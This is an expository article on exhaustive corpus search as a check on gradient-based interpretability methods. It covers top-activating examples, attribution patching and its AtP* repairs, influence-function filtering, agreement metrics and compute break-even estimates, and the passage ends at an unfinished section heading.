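# Exhaustive corpus search as a check on neural-network explanations

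## What a corpus search is and what it is used to check

Exhaustive corpus search is a way to find out what a part of a neural network responds to. A researcher runs the network on every item in a fixed collection of texts or images, records one number per item, and keeps the items with the highest numbers. This is slow for large models and collections, but the result contains no estimates, so researchers use it to check faster methods. Most of those methods use gradients to predict what a run of the network would produce, instead of running it.

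### Units, gradients and latents

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. A neuron is one entry in one of these lists. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 that receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer below. The neuron multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products and outputs 0.666. If the sum had been negative, a common rule called ReLU would have changed it to zero. The output is called the neuron's activation, and it depends on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

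Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for a single dimension of the output of any component, so one layer of BERT base, an early language model, has 768 neurons. "Unit" is an even broader term for any single number inside a network or at its output that someone wants to explain. For example, the grade that a reward model (a network trained to score another model's answers) gives to an answer is a unit.

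A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass works back from one chosen number to compute its gradient. For each input or internal value, the gradient gives how fast the chosen number would change if that value changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass computes all these rates together, so gradient-based methods need little compute. But the gradient describes the network only near its present state, and people mostly want to know about large changes, such as the loss of a whole word.

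Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work instead explains latents, which are directions in a layer's activations that a second, smaller network has learned. The smaller network is usually a sparse autoencoder. It encodes the layer's activations h as a much longer list z, rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z, and trains to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ (*Latent Terms*, 2026). The first term penalises lost information. The second penalises activity in z, so that each input switches on only a few latents. The rationale, according to *Position* (2025), is that a dataset may span a great many concepts while any one sentence contains few of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) worked with 425,984 latents across the 26 layers of one model.

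### The definition

A corpus search computes a score s(x) for every item x in a corpus D and returns the k items with the highest scores. These form a set T of k items such that s(x) ≥ s(y) for every x in T and every y in D but outside T. The corpus maximum is the highest score in D. The procedure has no random starting point and no step size to tune, so two people with the same model, corpus and score should get the same items, except where scores tie.

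The result is exact only for the chosen D and s. Sajjad and colleagues point out that a neuron may represent a concept that does not appear in the corpus, in which case searching the corpus will not find it.

The dependence on s gets less attention. A language model computes an activation at every token (a word or piece of a word), so a search needs a rule for reducing a sentence's activations to one number. The peak is a common choice and the mean is another. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that write text to activate a chosen latent, reports that the examples with the highest peaks often have rather low means. Searching by peak and searching by mean can therefore return different lists from the same model and corpus, even though both lists are exact.

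### Three questions in one

"Which inputs drive the output?" can mean at least three things. Each has an exhaustive method and a gradient-based shortcut.

Corpus search checks every input in a corpus to find which ones activate a unit most strongly. The shortcut is to skip the corpus and build an input by gradient ascent. This method starts from noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the input, moves the input a little in that direction, and repeats. Strictly speaking, this answers a different question, since the resulting optimised input need not exist anywhere outside the experiment. *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, presents that as an advantage, on the ground that optimisation separates what causes an activation from what merely tends to accompany the cause. For example, if every picture of an aeroplane in a corpus also shows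 sky, the top pictures alone can't show which of the two activates the unit.

It can also mean asking which parts of an input, or of the model, change the output when altered. Here the exhaustive method is to alter each part in turn and run the model again. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, did this with words. They deleted one word from a sentence, ran the network on the shortened sentence, and scored the word as one minus the cosine similarity between the network's final states with and without it. A higher score means a more important word. For internal parts, the usual technique is activation patching, which means replacing a single activation with its value on a different input to see how the output changes.

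Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the shortcuts. For an input with d features, altering each one takes at least on the order of d runs, whereas a gradient takes one or a few passes. For internal parts, attribution patching multiplies the difference between an activation's two values by the gradient at that activation:

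estimated effect ≈ (other value − present value) × gradient

Two forward passes and one backward pass then give an estimate for every component of the model.

The remaining sense concerns which training examples the output depends on. Leave-one-out retraining removes one example, retrains the model and measures the difference, so testing n examples takes n more training runs. An influence function estimates the same difference without retraining, from the gradient of the loss and the inverse of its matrix of second derivatives. Although it uses second derivatives, the estimate is first-order in the weight of the removed example, meaning that it treats the outcome as linear in that weight.

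Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution to input features, to model components and to training data uses the same few techniques from different perspectives. That seems right, so a failure of linear approximation in one area is a reason to look for it in the others. Corpus search doesn't fit their scheme, though, because their methods start from a given output and attribute it to features, components or training data, while a corpus search starts from a unit and ranks whole inputs. It can find the sentence that activates a neuron most strongly without showing which word was responsible.

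### Five sentences and one neuron

Suppose a neuron has the value 2f + 5·max(0, m − 1), where f is the number of food words in a sentence and m the number of music words. The second term comes from a unit in the previous layer that outputs zero unless the sentence has at least two music words. The corpus has five sentences.

A full search computes the neuron's value for every sentence in the corpus. An alternative that needs less compute takes the gradient once, at a blank sentence where f (food) and m (music) are both 0. The slope there is 2 for food and 0 for music, because a tiny increase in m alone doesn't change the neuron's value. The estimate for any sentence is therefore 2f.

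| Sentence | f | m | Exact value | Exact rank | Estimate | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, bread, cheese and rice. | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Flute and drum, then cake. | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Buy bread, cheese and rice. | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| She bought soup and rice. | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It rained all last night. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Both rankings put the soup sentence first, but they differ on second place, and the estimate drops the flute sentence to fourth. Anyone who read only the estimated top three would conclude that this is a food neuron and have no reason to suspect music.

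A different starting point doesn't cure this. At the flute sentence the slope for music is 5, and the estimates for the five sentences, in the order of the table, become 3, 7, 1, −1 and −5. Now the flute sentence comes first, ahead of the true winner. The gradient ranking depends on where one takes the gradient, and the corpus ranking has no such dependence. (Real language models represent words as vectors rather than counts, but the same thing happens there: a component that is switched off at the starting point contributes nothing to the gradient.)

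### Measuring agreement

Checking the claim that the two methods agree requires a stated measure of agreement, and the common measures can give very different results on the same data.

Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of values, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. It is 0.75 for the exact values and the blank-sentence estimates in the table. Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. The rank differences in the table are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, so Σd² is 6 and the rank correlation is 0.70.

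Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest items that two lists have in common. In the table it is 1 for k = 1, one half for k = 2 and two thirds for k = 3. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines this measure for explanations of single predictions. It also defines a stricter measure, rank agreement, which counts an item only if it holds the same position in both lists. Rank agreement for the top three sentences in the table is one third.

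Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who use such explanations at work. Twenty-four thought that raw importance values from different methods were not directly comparable, which counts against Pearson correlation as a measure. They said they typically look at the top five to ten features, which counts against any correlation over the whole list, because it would mostly reflect features they don't usually look at.

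A fast method can achieve a high rank correlation with the true ranking and still miss every top item. Suppose it ranks 100 items correctly except that it swaps the true top ten, in order, with the next ten. Twenty items are each off by ten places, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 2,000 and the rank correlation is 0.988, yet the top-ten overlap is zero. The problem is worse with 1,000 items, where a method could put the ten strongest at the bottom of the list, keep the other 990 in the correct order, and still reach 0.94.

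Pearson correlation can also be high despite ranking errors when one value is much larger than the rest. For example, the values 100, 5, 4, 3, 2 and the estimates 100, 2, 3, 4, 5 correlate above 0.99, although the estimates reverse the order of the last four items.

Overlap can also mislead if k is large relative to the length of the list. For example, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features in a dataset that describes criminal defendants by only seven. Two random rankings of seven features share 71% of their top five on average, and always at least 60%. In a corpus of a million sentences, two random top tens would almost never overlap, so even a modest overlap is informative.

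The natural way to compare an optimised input with a corpus is the activation ratio, which is the unit's value on the optimised input divided by its maximum value on the corpus. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) give examples in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. For one neuron, the five-word sequence with the highest value in a corpus of image captions was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48.44. Their optimiser found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", at 64.46, which gives a ratio of 1.33.

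A ratio below 1 shows that the optimiser failed, since the corpus already contains a stronger input. A ratio above 1 doesn't show that the optimiser found the strongest possible input. In the toy example, gradient ascent from the blank sentence with room for five words would add only food words and reach 10, a ratio of 1.25 against the corpus maximum of 8, but five music words would have reached 20. The ratio also needs a unit with a meaningful zero. For example, adding a constant to every score of a reward model changes the ratio without changing the model's preferences.

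### Where the two approaches came from

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, began with the idea of a corpus search and gave it up within a paragraph. One could look for the training or test samples with the highest activation, they wrote, but then one must decide how many to keep and how to combine them, and it is hard to tell by inspection which part of a sample was responsible. So they dropped the restriction to existing samples and looked for the input of fixed size that maximises the unit:

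x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation and ρ is a fixed norm. If the norm weren't fixed, one could often raise the activation just by scaling up the image.

They tested this on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images, with nine random starts for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because such a function may have several peaks. On 20 × 20 patches, the starts no longer converged on one solution. They compared this technique with two others by eye and said they lacked an objective measure.

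Corpus search came back into use as larger image collections became available. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) ran 200,000 images through two networks and kept the images that activated each unit most. To address Erhan and colleagues' concern about which part of an image was responsible, they covered each top image with a small patch at about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded how the activation changed. In one late layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, the wiring allowed a unit to depend on a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected it was on average 72 pixels wide.

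In a 2017 journal article, Kádár and colleagues applied the method to text and named their version "top K contexts" after Zhou and colleagues' top images. Their network read image captions one word at a time. They ran every sentence of a caption corpus through it, recorded every unit's activation at every word, and sorted the activations for each unit. The top 20 three-word contexts for one unit all had to do with home electronics. Another unit, in the half of the network that predicted the next word, was most active where a vehicle came before a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving". They interpreted this pattern as a template that combined meaning with syntax.

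Poerner and colleagues, who named the method "corpus search", doubted that such interpretations were reliable. If a corpus contains few ungrammatical sentences, a unit can look sensitive to grammar even though the search hasn't tested that sensitivity.

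## What exhaustive search costs, and when a cheaper search pays

Poerner and colleagues worry that a corpus may lack some kinds of text, which is a reason to search a larger one. The size of the corpus a researcher can practically search depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of units the search covers.

### One pass through the corpus

The program feeds the corpus through the model once, in batches. For every unit, it keeps a list of the k highest-scoring items so far. A new item replaces the lowest-scoring item on a unit's list if it scores higher for that unit. After the last item, each list holds the exact top k. A researcher can rank by both peak and mean in the same pass by keeping a list for each.

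The lists take little memory. For the 425,984 latents in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, storing every value at every token of a billion-token corpus, at two bytes a value, would take about 850 terabytes. Storing only a list of the top 20 items for each latent, at eight bytes per item for its score and number together, takes 68 megabytes. Replacements become rare as the pass goes on. If items arrive in random order, the i-th item has a probability of k/i of entering a given list, so over N items a list receives about k(1 + ln(N/k)) entries. For two million passages and k = 20, that is about 250. Several machines can each search part of the corpus and merge their lists at the end, because an item in the overall top k must also be in the top k of its own part.

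Nearly all the computation goes into running the model. For each token, each weight multiplies one number and the program adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Hence

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

This leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which matter little for short passages and more for long ones.

A single forward pass on a sentence gives the values of all the neurons. A latent takes a little more computation, because the program must also multiply the layer's activations by that latent's encoder weights. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, each layer outputs 2,304 numbers, so one latent adds about 4,600 operations per token to the 4 billion that the model needs.

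With optimisation, however, the researcher has to start again for each unit, because every step changes the input to suit that unit alone.

### The break-even point

The ADAPT optimiser (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) builds a short text that activates a chosen latent. It first runs a tree search over likely next tokens, then swaps tokens, partly with the help of gradients. A run for one latent of Gemma 2 2B took about 80 seconds on a single NVIDIA A40 GPU.

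For the corpus search, assume 2 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens and a sustained speed of 6 × 10¹³ operations a second. The pass then takes

2 × (2 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

4 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (6 × 10¹³) ≈ 66,700 seconds, or 18.5 hours

and 66,700 ÷ 80 ≈ 830. So optimisation uses less GPU time for fewer than about 830 latents, and corpus search uses less for more. The cost of the encoder weights hardly moves this figure, because each further latent adds less than a tenth of a second to the pass.

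The main benchmark in *ADAPT* has 486 latents. Optimisation takes 80 seconds per latent, or 10.8 hours per method, so it was faster than a corpus pass there. Optimising for all 425,984 latents would take 394 days, while a corpus pass with all their encoders would take about 28 hours.

The corpus size is the easiest assumption to change. With 100 million tokens, the pass takes under two hours and the break-even falls to about 83 latents. But a random tenth of a corpus has a one in ten chance of containing the item with the highest score, and on average contains two of the true top 20. That may be enough to guess what a latent responds to, but it is a worse basis for judging an optimiser, because a smaller corpus tends to have a lower maximum, which raises the activation ratio even if the optimised input is no better.

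The assumed speed is less certain, and the comparison somewhat favours exhaustive search. The 80 seconds for an ADAPT run is a measured time, whereas 6 × 10¹³ operations a second is a guess at what a GPU sustains on large, well-filled batches. By a rough count from the published settings, the run's main loop scores something like 100,000 tokens, which would take about seven seconds at the assumed speed. The initial tree search, the backward passes and poor use of the GPU on ten-token prompts presumably account for most of the remaining time. If better code cut a run to 20 seconds, the break-even would rise to about 3,300 latents.

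Only the exhaustive corpus pass is guaranteed to find the corpus maximum. Some of the optimised inputs in *ADAPT* fell short of it.

Often someone else has already run the search. Cardoso and colleagues took the corpus maxima for their comparison from Neuronpedia, an online database that stores top-activating texts for published latents. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, likewise reused published descriptions when they studied 4,160 latents of Gemma 2 2B and several thousand units of other models. Reuse takes almost no computation, but it works only for published units. A researcher who has just found a new direction in a model, or wants inputs that activate two latents together, needs a new search. For one such objective, optimisation takes 80 seconds, compared with 18.5 hours for search.

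Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose a different way to reduce computation: skip the activating inputs and describe a unit by its effect on the model's output. One of their methods multiplies the unit's vector by the model's output matrix to find the tokens it promotes most. The other holds the unit at a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, to find which output tokens change most. This second method uses 1,024 tokens per unit, compared with a billion for the corpus.

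They then tested each description by having a language model write some sentences that should activate the unit according to the description and some that should not. The description passed if the first set activated the unit more on average. Descriptions based on top corpus examples generally did better on this test than those that took less compute to produce. The latter did better when the task was to recognise text that the model had written with the unit's activation increased. They can therefore save compute for someone who wants to steer a model with a unit, but they don't replace a corpus search for someone who wants to know what the unit responds to.

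### Searches that grow faster

A corpus pass takes the least compute of the exhaustive methods in this field, because its compute grows only in proportion to the size of the corpus. The other methods' compute grows faster, or their basic step takes much more of it.

| Question | Exhaustive method | Gradient-based shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Which items in a corpus activate a unit most? | One forward pass per item, for all units together | One optimisation run per unit |
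| Which of all possible inputs of length L activate it most? | V^L forward passes, for a vocabulary of V tokens | One optimisation run per unit |
| Which of k components matter on n inputs? | About n × k forward passes | About 2n forward and n backward passes |
| Which of n training examples matter? | n training runs beyond the original | One gradient per example and per query, plus the curvature |

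Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Running a 2-billion-parameter model on every one-token input takes about 17 seconds at the speed assumed above, and researchers have run such a search on a reward model. There are about 6.6 × 10¹⁰ two-token inputs, which would take about 50 days even if the program computed each first token once and reused the result. Three-token inputs would take about 35,000 years. For inputs longer than two tokens, an exhaustive search therefore has to cover a chosen collection instead of every possible input.

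The computation needed to test every component depends on how finely one divides the model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) treats a model as a graph in which an edge runs from one component to another if the first's output feeds directly into the second. Gemma 2 2B has over 79,000 such edges and Llama 3.1 8B has over 1.5 million. An edge's importance is the average change in performance when one disables it. Sun computed this for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in the number of digits in each operand. Measuring every edge in Gemma exactly, with a single pair of prompts for each kind of problem, would have taken about 5 million forward passes, and averaging over many prompts would multiply that number. Gradient methods estimate the importance of all the edges together in a few passes.

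Testing single neurons takes even more computation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron at each token position as a separate component. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion such components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them one at a time would take about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, or 200 years at the assumed speed. A careful program could save perhaps half of that by not recomputing the layers below each patch. This measures each component only on its own. Finding the smallest set of components that together produce a behaviour is even harder, because the number of possible sets doubles with every component added.

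The basic step of leave-one-out retraining takes the most computation, and one run per example isn't always enough. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds can produce different models, and the effect of one example can easily be smaller than that difference. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated their measurements with 50 random seeds. For each seed, they trained one small language model on 1,024 text sequences and 50 more models that each lacked one sequence. Measuring the effects of 50 examples this way took 2,550 training runs. Doing the same for all 232,585 sequences in the full corpus would take more than 11 million.

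### Filtering first

The usual answer to such costs is a staged search. A cheap filter scores all N candidates, and the exact method then measures only the best M of them. The total cost is

N × (cost of filter per candidate) + M × (cost of exact measurement)

Filtering saves a great deal of compute when M is far below N and the filter itself takes little. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as the filter for activation patching. They sort all components by estimated effect size, then patch them one at a time from the top of the list. For Chinchilla, exact checks on the top 1,024 components would take about a thousand forward passes instead of 2.7 billion.

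The exact measurement corrects only estimates that are too high. A component whose estimate is too low never reaches the exact stage, so nobody learns of the error. Kramár and colleagues likewise note that false positives are rarely a problem, but false negatives are hard to find without verifying everything.

That may be tolerable for someone who only wants a few important components, but it makes a test of the gradient estimate circular. Suppose, in the earlier example of five sentences about food and music, that the filter uses the gradient at the blank sentence and keeps the three sentences with the highest estimates. For those three, the estimates happen to equal the exact values, so the staged check finds perfect agreement. But it never computes an exact score for the flute sentence, which is the second-strongest in the corpus.

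Kramár and colleagues avoided this circularity by patching every component where it was computationally feasible, on short prompts in models of up to 12 billion parameters. They found components whose true effects were large but whose estimated effects were low. Such a result carries over to a larger model or a longer prompt only if the estimate's errors are similar there, and we are assuming that nobody can run the complete check at that scale.

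Another option is a filter unrelated to the method under test. Strictly speaking, this removes the circularity, but the filter brings its own bias. The clearest example is *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which looked for the training sequences that most influenced particular answers of language models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence score needs the gradient of the loss on each training sequence, which would have taken too much compute for the whole training set.

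Their filter was TF-IDF, a standard way of ranking documents by the words they share with a query. In their version, a token that occurs in both the query and the document adds its rarity weight to the document's score:

weight = ln((C − c + 0.5)/(c + 0.5) + 1)

Here C is the number of documents and c is the number that contain the token. In a collection of 10 million documents, a token found in half of them adds 0.69 to the score, while a token found in 100 adds 11.5. So a few shared rare words outweigh many shared common ones. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 sequences with the highest scores for each query and computed influence only for those.

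They gave two reasons for distrusting the results. When two queries produced different lists of influential sequences, the difference could have come from the word matching rather than the model. A filter based on shared words also removes text that is related in meaning but worded differently, and they most wanted to find cases in which a model had generalised from such text.

Their later results suggest that this bias gets worse as models grow. In one query, an AI assistant rejected a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness because it would encourage "a race to the bottom". For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequence was a passage about parody that happened to contain the same phrase. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it was a passage about designing a cleaning robot's objective so that the robot does no damage. A filter based on word overlap would favour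 the parody passage and could easily reject the robot one. A researcher who validated the filter on the small model might therefore find little wrong with it.

### What replaced the text filter

Grosse and colleagues moved to an unfiltered search. The gradient on a training sequence doesn't depend on the query, so they computed it once and compared it with many queries, just as one corpus pass gives lists for many units. A query's gradient is about as large as the model, so they compressed its matrices to rank 32 to fit hundreds of queries in memory at once. The compression hardly changed the scores.

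They still couldn't search everything, so they estimated how many unfiltered sequences they would need to search to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten. They based the estimate on a power law fitted to the highest scores from a scan of 5 million sequences. For most queries the answer was about 5 million. The filter was thus good at finding influential text, since its top ten from 10,000 candidates were as influential as the top ten from about 5 million unfiltered sequences. That doesn't answer the objection about bias, because ten equally influential sequences can be of a quite different kind.

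The rest of the study scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. A gradient takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so the scan takes roughly 1.6 × 10²¹ operations for the largest model, or ten months on one GPU at the speed assumed earlier. That much computation makes sense only if many queries share it.

Later methods instead compute the gradient of every training example once, compress it by random projection and store it on disk. For each new query, they compute one gradient and compare it with the stored ones. *LoRIF* compresses the stored gradients further. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, Li and colleagues report 68 to 72 hours of preparation on one H200 GPU, depending on the settings. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million examples, their method took 186 to 200 hours on two H200s.

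They also work out when the extra preparation pays, by the same reasoning as for latents:

break-even = extra preparation time ÷ time saved per batch of queries

The 72-hour index for the 7-billion-parameter model takes four hours longer to build than the index for LoGRA, an earlier method. A batch of 1,000 queries then takes 470 seconds instead of 782, so the time saved on queries makes up for the longer build after about 46 batches. For a single batch, LoGRA takes less time overall, but its index takes up more than twice the disk space.

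A stored index gives every example a score, so no example drops out just because it uses different words. But compression can still push an influential example far down the ranking. The indexes described here also cover fine-tuning data, which is much smaller than a language model's pretraining text.

### Sampling the rejects

Whatever the filter, a researcher can check it by taking a random sample of the candidates it rejected and measuring them exactly. If a share p of the rejects have a large effect, the chance that m independent draws contain none of them is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

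p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. So if m random rejects include no large effect, the share of large effects among all the rejects is below about 3/m, with 95% confidence. For example, 300 clean draws bound it at 1%.

The researcher must decide what counts as a large effect before checking any rejects. A natural threshold is the lowest exact score on the final top-k list, because any reject above it belongs on the list. The researcher must also draw from all the rejects with equal probability. Checking only those just below the cut-off gives no bound on the rest, and the worst errors of a gradient estimate may be at the bottom of the ranking. If the sample contains one large effect, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/m. Finding that effect is probably more useful than the bound, because it provides a case to study.

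The rule bounds only the share of rejects with large effects, and in a large corpus even a small share can be many sequences. Suppose a filter keeps 10,000 of 10 million sequences, and 3,000 random rejects contain no large effect. The bound is 0.1%, which allows for nearly 10,000 missed sequences, about as many as the filter kept. Lowering the bound to ten sequences would require measuring over a quarter of the corpus, and being 95% sure of catching one particular sequence would require measuring 95% of the rejects. A random audit can therefore show that a filter doesn't lose influential sequences wholesale, but it can't confirm a corpus maximum without nearly repeating the exhaustive search.

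When the search is over model components, each run can test many of them at once. Kramár and colleagues patch a random subset of the components, measure the combined effect, and repeat this many times with new subsets. For each component, they compare the average effect of the runs that included it with the average of those that didn't. If the effects of separate components roughly add up, the difference estimates that component's own effect, and a standard statistical test gives an upper bound on that effect. They used this method to bound the largest effect of any component outside the top 1,024 on the gradient method's list, at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%.

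This is a stronger statement than the 3/m rule can give. With 3,000 clean draws from Chinchilla's 2.7 billion components, the rule would still allow for 2.7 million large effects. The subset method bounds the size of every remaining effect, and it uses no gradients, so it doesn't inherit the filter's errors. It does assume that effects add up. A component that matters only when another is left unpatched could have a large effect when patched alone but little effect in runs that patch many components together.

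## When a gradient estimate matches an exact measurement

A first-order estimate treats a curve as a straight line, so its accuracy depends on the size of the change and how much the curve bends over that range. Model components are a good test case because a researcher can measure every component's effect exactly in a small model and compare it with the estimate.

### The estimate and its error

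Take a smooth function f of one number. If the number moves from x to x + d, the exact change in f is d times the average slope on the way:

f(x + d) − f(x) = d × (average slope between x and x + d)

A first-order estimate uses the slope at the starting point, f′(x), in place of the average. It is exact if the slope stays constant. If not, Taylor's theorem gives the error in terms of the second derivative f″, which is the rate at which the slope itself changes:

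f(x + d) − f(x) = f′(x)·d + ½f″(x)·d² + remainder

The remainder is at most L|d|³/6, where L is the fastest rate at which f″ changes between the start and end of the change. When d is small, the squared term usually makes up most of the error, so halving d halves the estimate but cuts its error to about a quarter.

For the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the gradient estimate is accurate for some changes in x and far off for others. The function rises from 0 to 1, is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 0.25, and is almost flat at both ends. When x moves from 0 to 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and the true change is 0.122. When x moves from 6 to −2, the slope at the start is only 0.0025, so the estimate is a fall of about 0.02, while the true fall is 0.88, roughly 45 times as large.

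Adding the squared term to the second estimate brings it to 0.10, which is still far too small. Further terms don't help, because the sigmoid's Taylor series at 6 converges only for moves shorter than about 6.8, and this move has length 8.

A model component usually outputs a list of numbers a, and a change to it is a list δ. If M is the output score of interest, the same expansion reads

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder

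Here ∇M is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The middle term is the curvature of M in the direction of the change.

### Two scores for every component

Kramár and colleagues use two prompts that ask which country a city is in, one naming Barcelona and the other Beijing. In activation patching, they rerun the Barcelona prompt with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the Beijing prompt. The exact effect is the resulting change in the log-probability of "Spain", the correct answer for Barcelona.

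The result is exact only for the chosen prompts and output score. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) examines how much such choices matter and notes that there is little consensus on them.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the gradient shortcut of the same name. In the notation above, its estimate for each component is ∇M·δ, with the gradient taken on the Barcelona prompt. The method never runs the model with a component changed, so it can't account for anything that happens between the component's two values.

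### Saturated attention

The false negatives that Kramár and colleagues found fall into two classes. One of them is the sigmoid's failure inside an attention head.

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the present one. The present token has a list of numbers called a query, and each token it can read from has a key. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its score. When that score falls from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 99.8% to 12%, but a gradient estimate from the starting score gives a fall of only two percentage points.

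According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.25%, that is a rise of about 6.

The fix is to compute the attention step exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For each query or key, the program computes the attention weights that the patch would produce, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes. The compute stays low because changing one key's score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other, so the program doesn't need a new softmax for each key.

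On the city prompts in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, this repair accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. How much it helps elsewhere depends on how much of an effect passes through attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* measured the effect of swapping a model's whole state at one point and found that 90% of the effect remained when the attention weights were frozen.

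### Cancelling effects

The other class of false negative comes from cancellation and doesn't require a flat region. A component can affect the output both directly and indirectly, through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient estimate is right about the direct effect but 10% too large for the indirect one, it gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90% below the true total.

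Kramár and colleagues' repair, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each of the model's L layers, each time with the gradient through that layer set to zero. It then combines the results without their signs:

GradDrop score = (sum of the L absolute estimates) ÷ (L − 1)

Suppose the model has 12 layers, the component sits in layer 3, and the indirect effect passes only through layer 8. Dropping layer 8 leaves an estimate of 10. Dropping layer 3 removes the component's own contribution and leaves 0, and dropping any of the other ten layers leaves 0.1. These estimates sum to 11, and dividing by 11 gives a score of 1. The score matches the true total by luck, but it is now ten times larger, which is enough to justify checking the component exactly.

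GradDrop takes L extra backward passes, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. In Pythia-12B it recovered three neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, as expected with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Cancellation also depends on the prompt, and GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts.

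They call the method with both repairs AtP*. Since it can still miss components, they pair it with the test on random subsets described earlier. In that test, they assume that each unchecked component has an effect of at least some size θ, then check whether there is enough evidence to reject that assumption.

The paper also derives the test's error when effects are not additive. If each component enters a subset with probability p and components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions. Smaller subsets reduce this bias, but each run then tests fewer components. The bound fell to the size of the largest real miss fairly early in a trial on a single prompt pair, and it kept falling as runs accumulated in a trial on many prompts, where no large miss existed.

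### A weak correlation with a useful ranking

An earlier result seems to count against the whole approach. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) estimated the effect of every edge in a small model that completes Python docstrings, then measured each effect exactly. A linear fit between the estimates and the measurements had an R² of 0.27, which is the square of a Pearson correlation of about 0.52.

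But they also found the estimates good at locating circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out a task. They ranked edges by estimated effect, kept the top k for every possible k, and compared the results with circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. This ranking method did better than ACDC, an automated method that tests edges by exact patching, on two of three tasks and on average across all three.

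The two findings concern different properties of the estimates. R² depends on their values, while locating a circuit only requires that its edges rank above the others. Suppose three circuit edges have exact effects of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and seven other edges have effects of 0.1 each. If the estimates for the circuit edges are 0.6, 0.8 and 3.2, and those for the rest are correct, then the top three estimates still pick out the circuit, but R² is only 0.27, mostly because of the 3.2.

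Syed and colleagues computed R² against exact patching, but they scored the rankings against human-found circuits, which they describe as imperfect. Their result shows that the estimates are useful for recovering those circuits, but not that a top-k list of estimates would match a top-k list of exact effects.

Syed and colleagues also report that the fitted line had a slope of 0.531, but this doesn't show that the estimates are about twice too large, as they concluded. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, and 0.531 is almost the same as the correlation of 0.52. So the exact and estimated scores have nearly equal spread, and scatter alone would produce such a slope. They do have direct evidence of overestimation for a few outlying edges. When they gradually moved an edge's activation from one value to the other, the output score rose steeply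 at first and then levelled off.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

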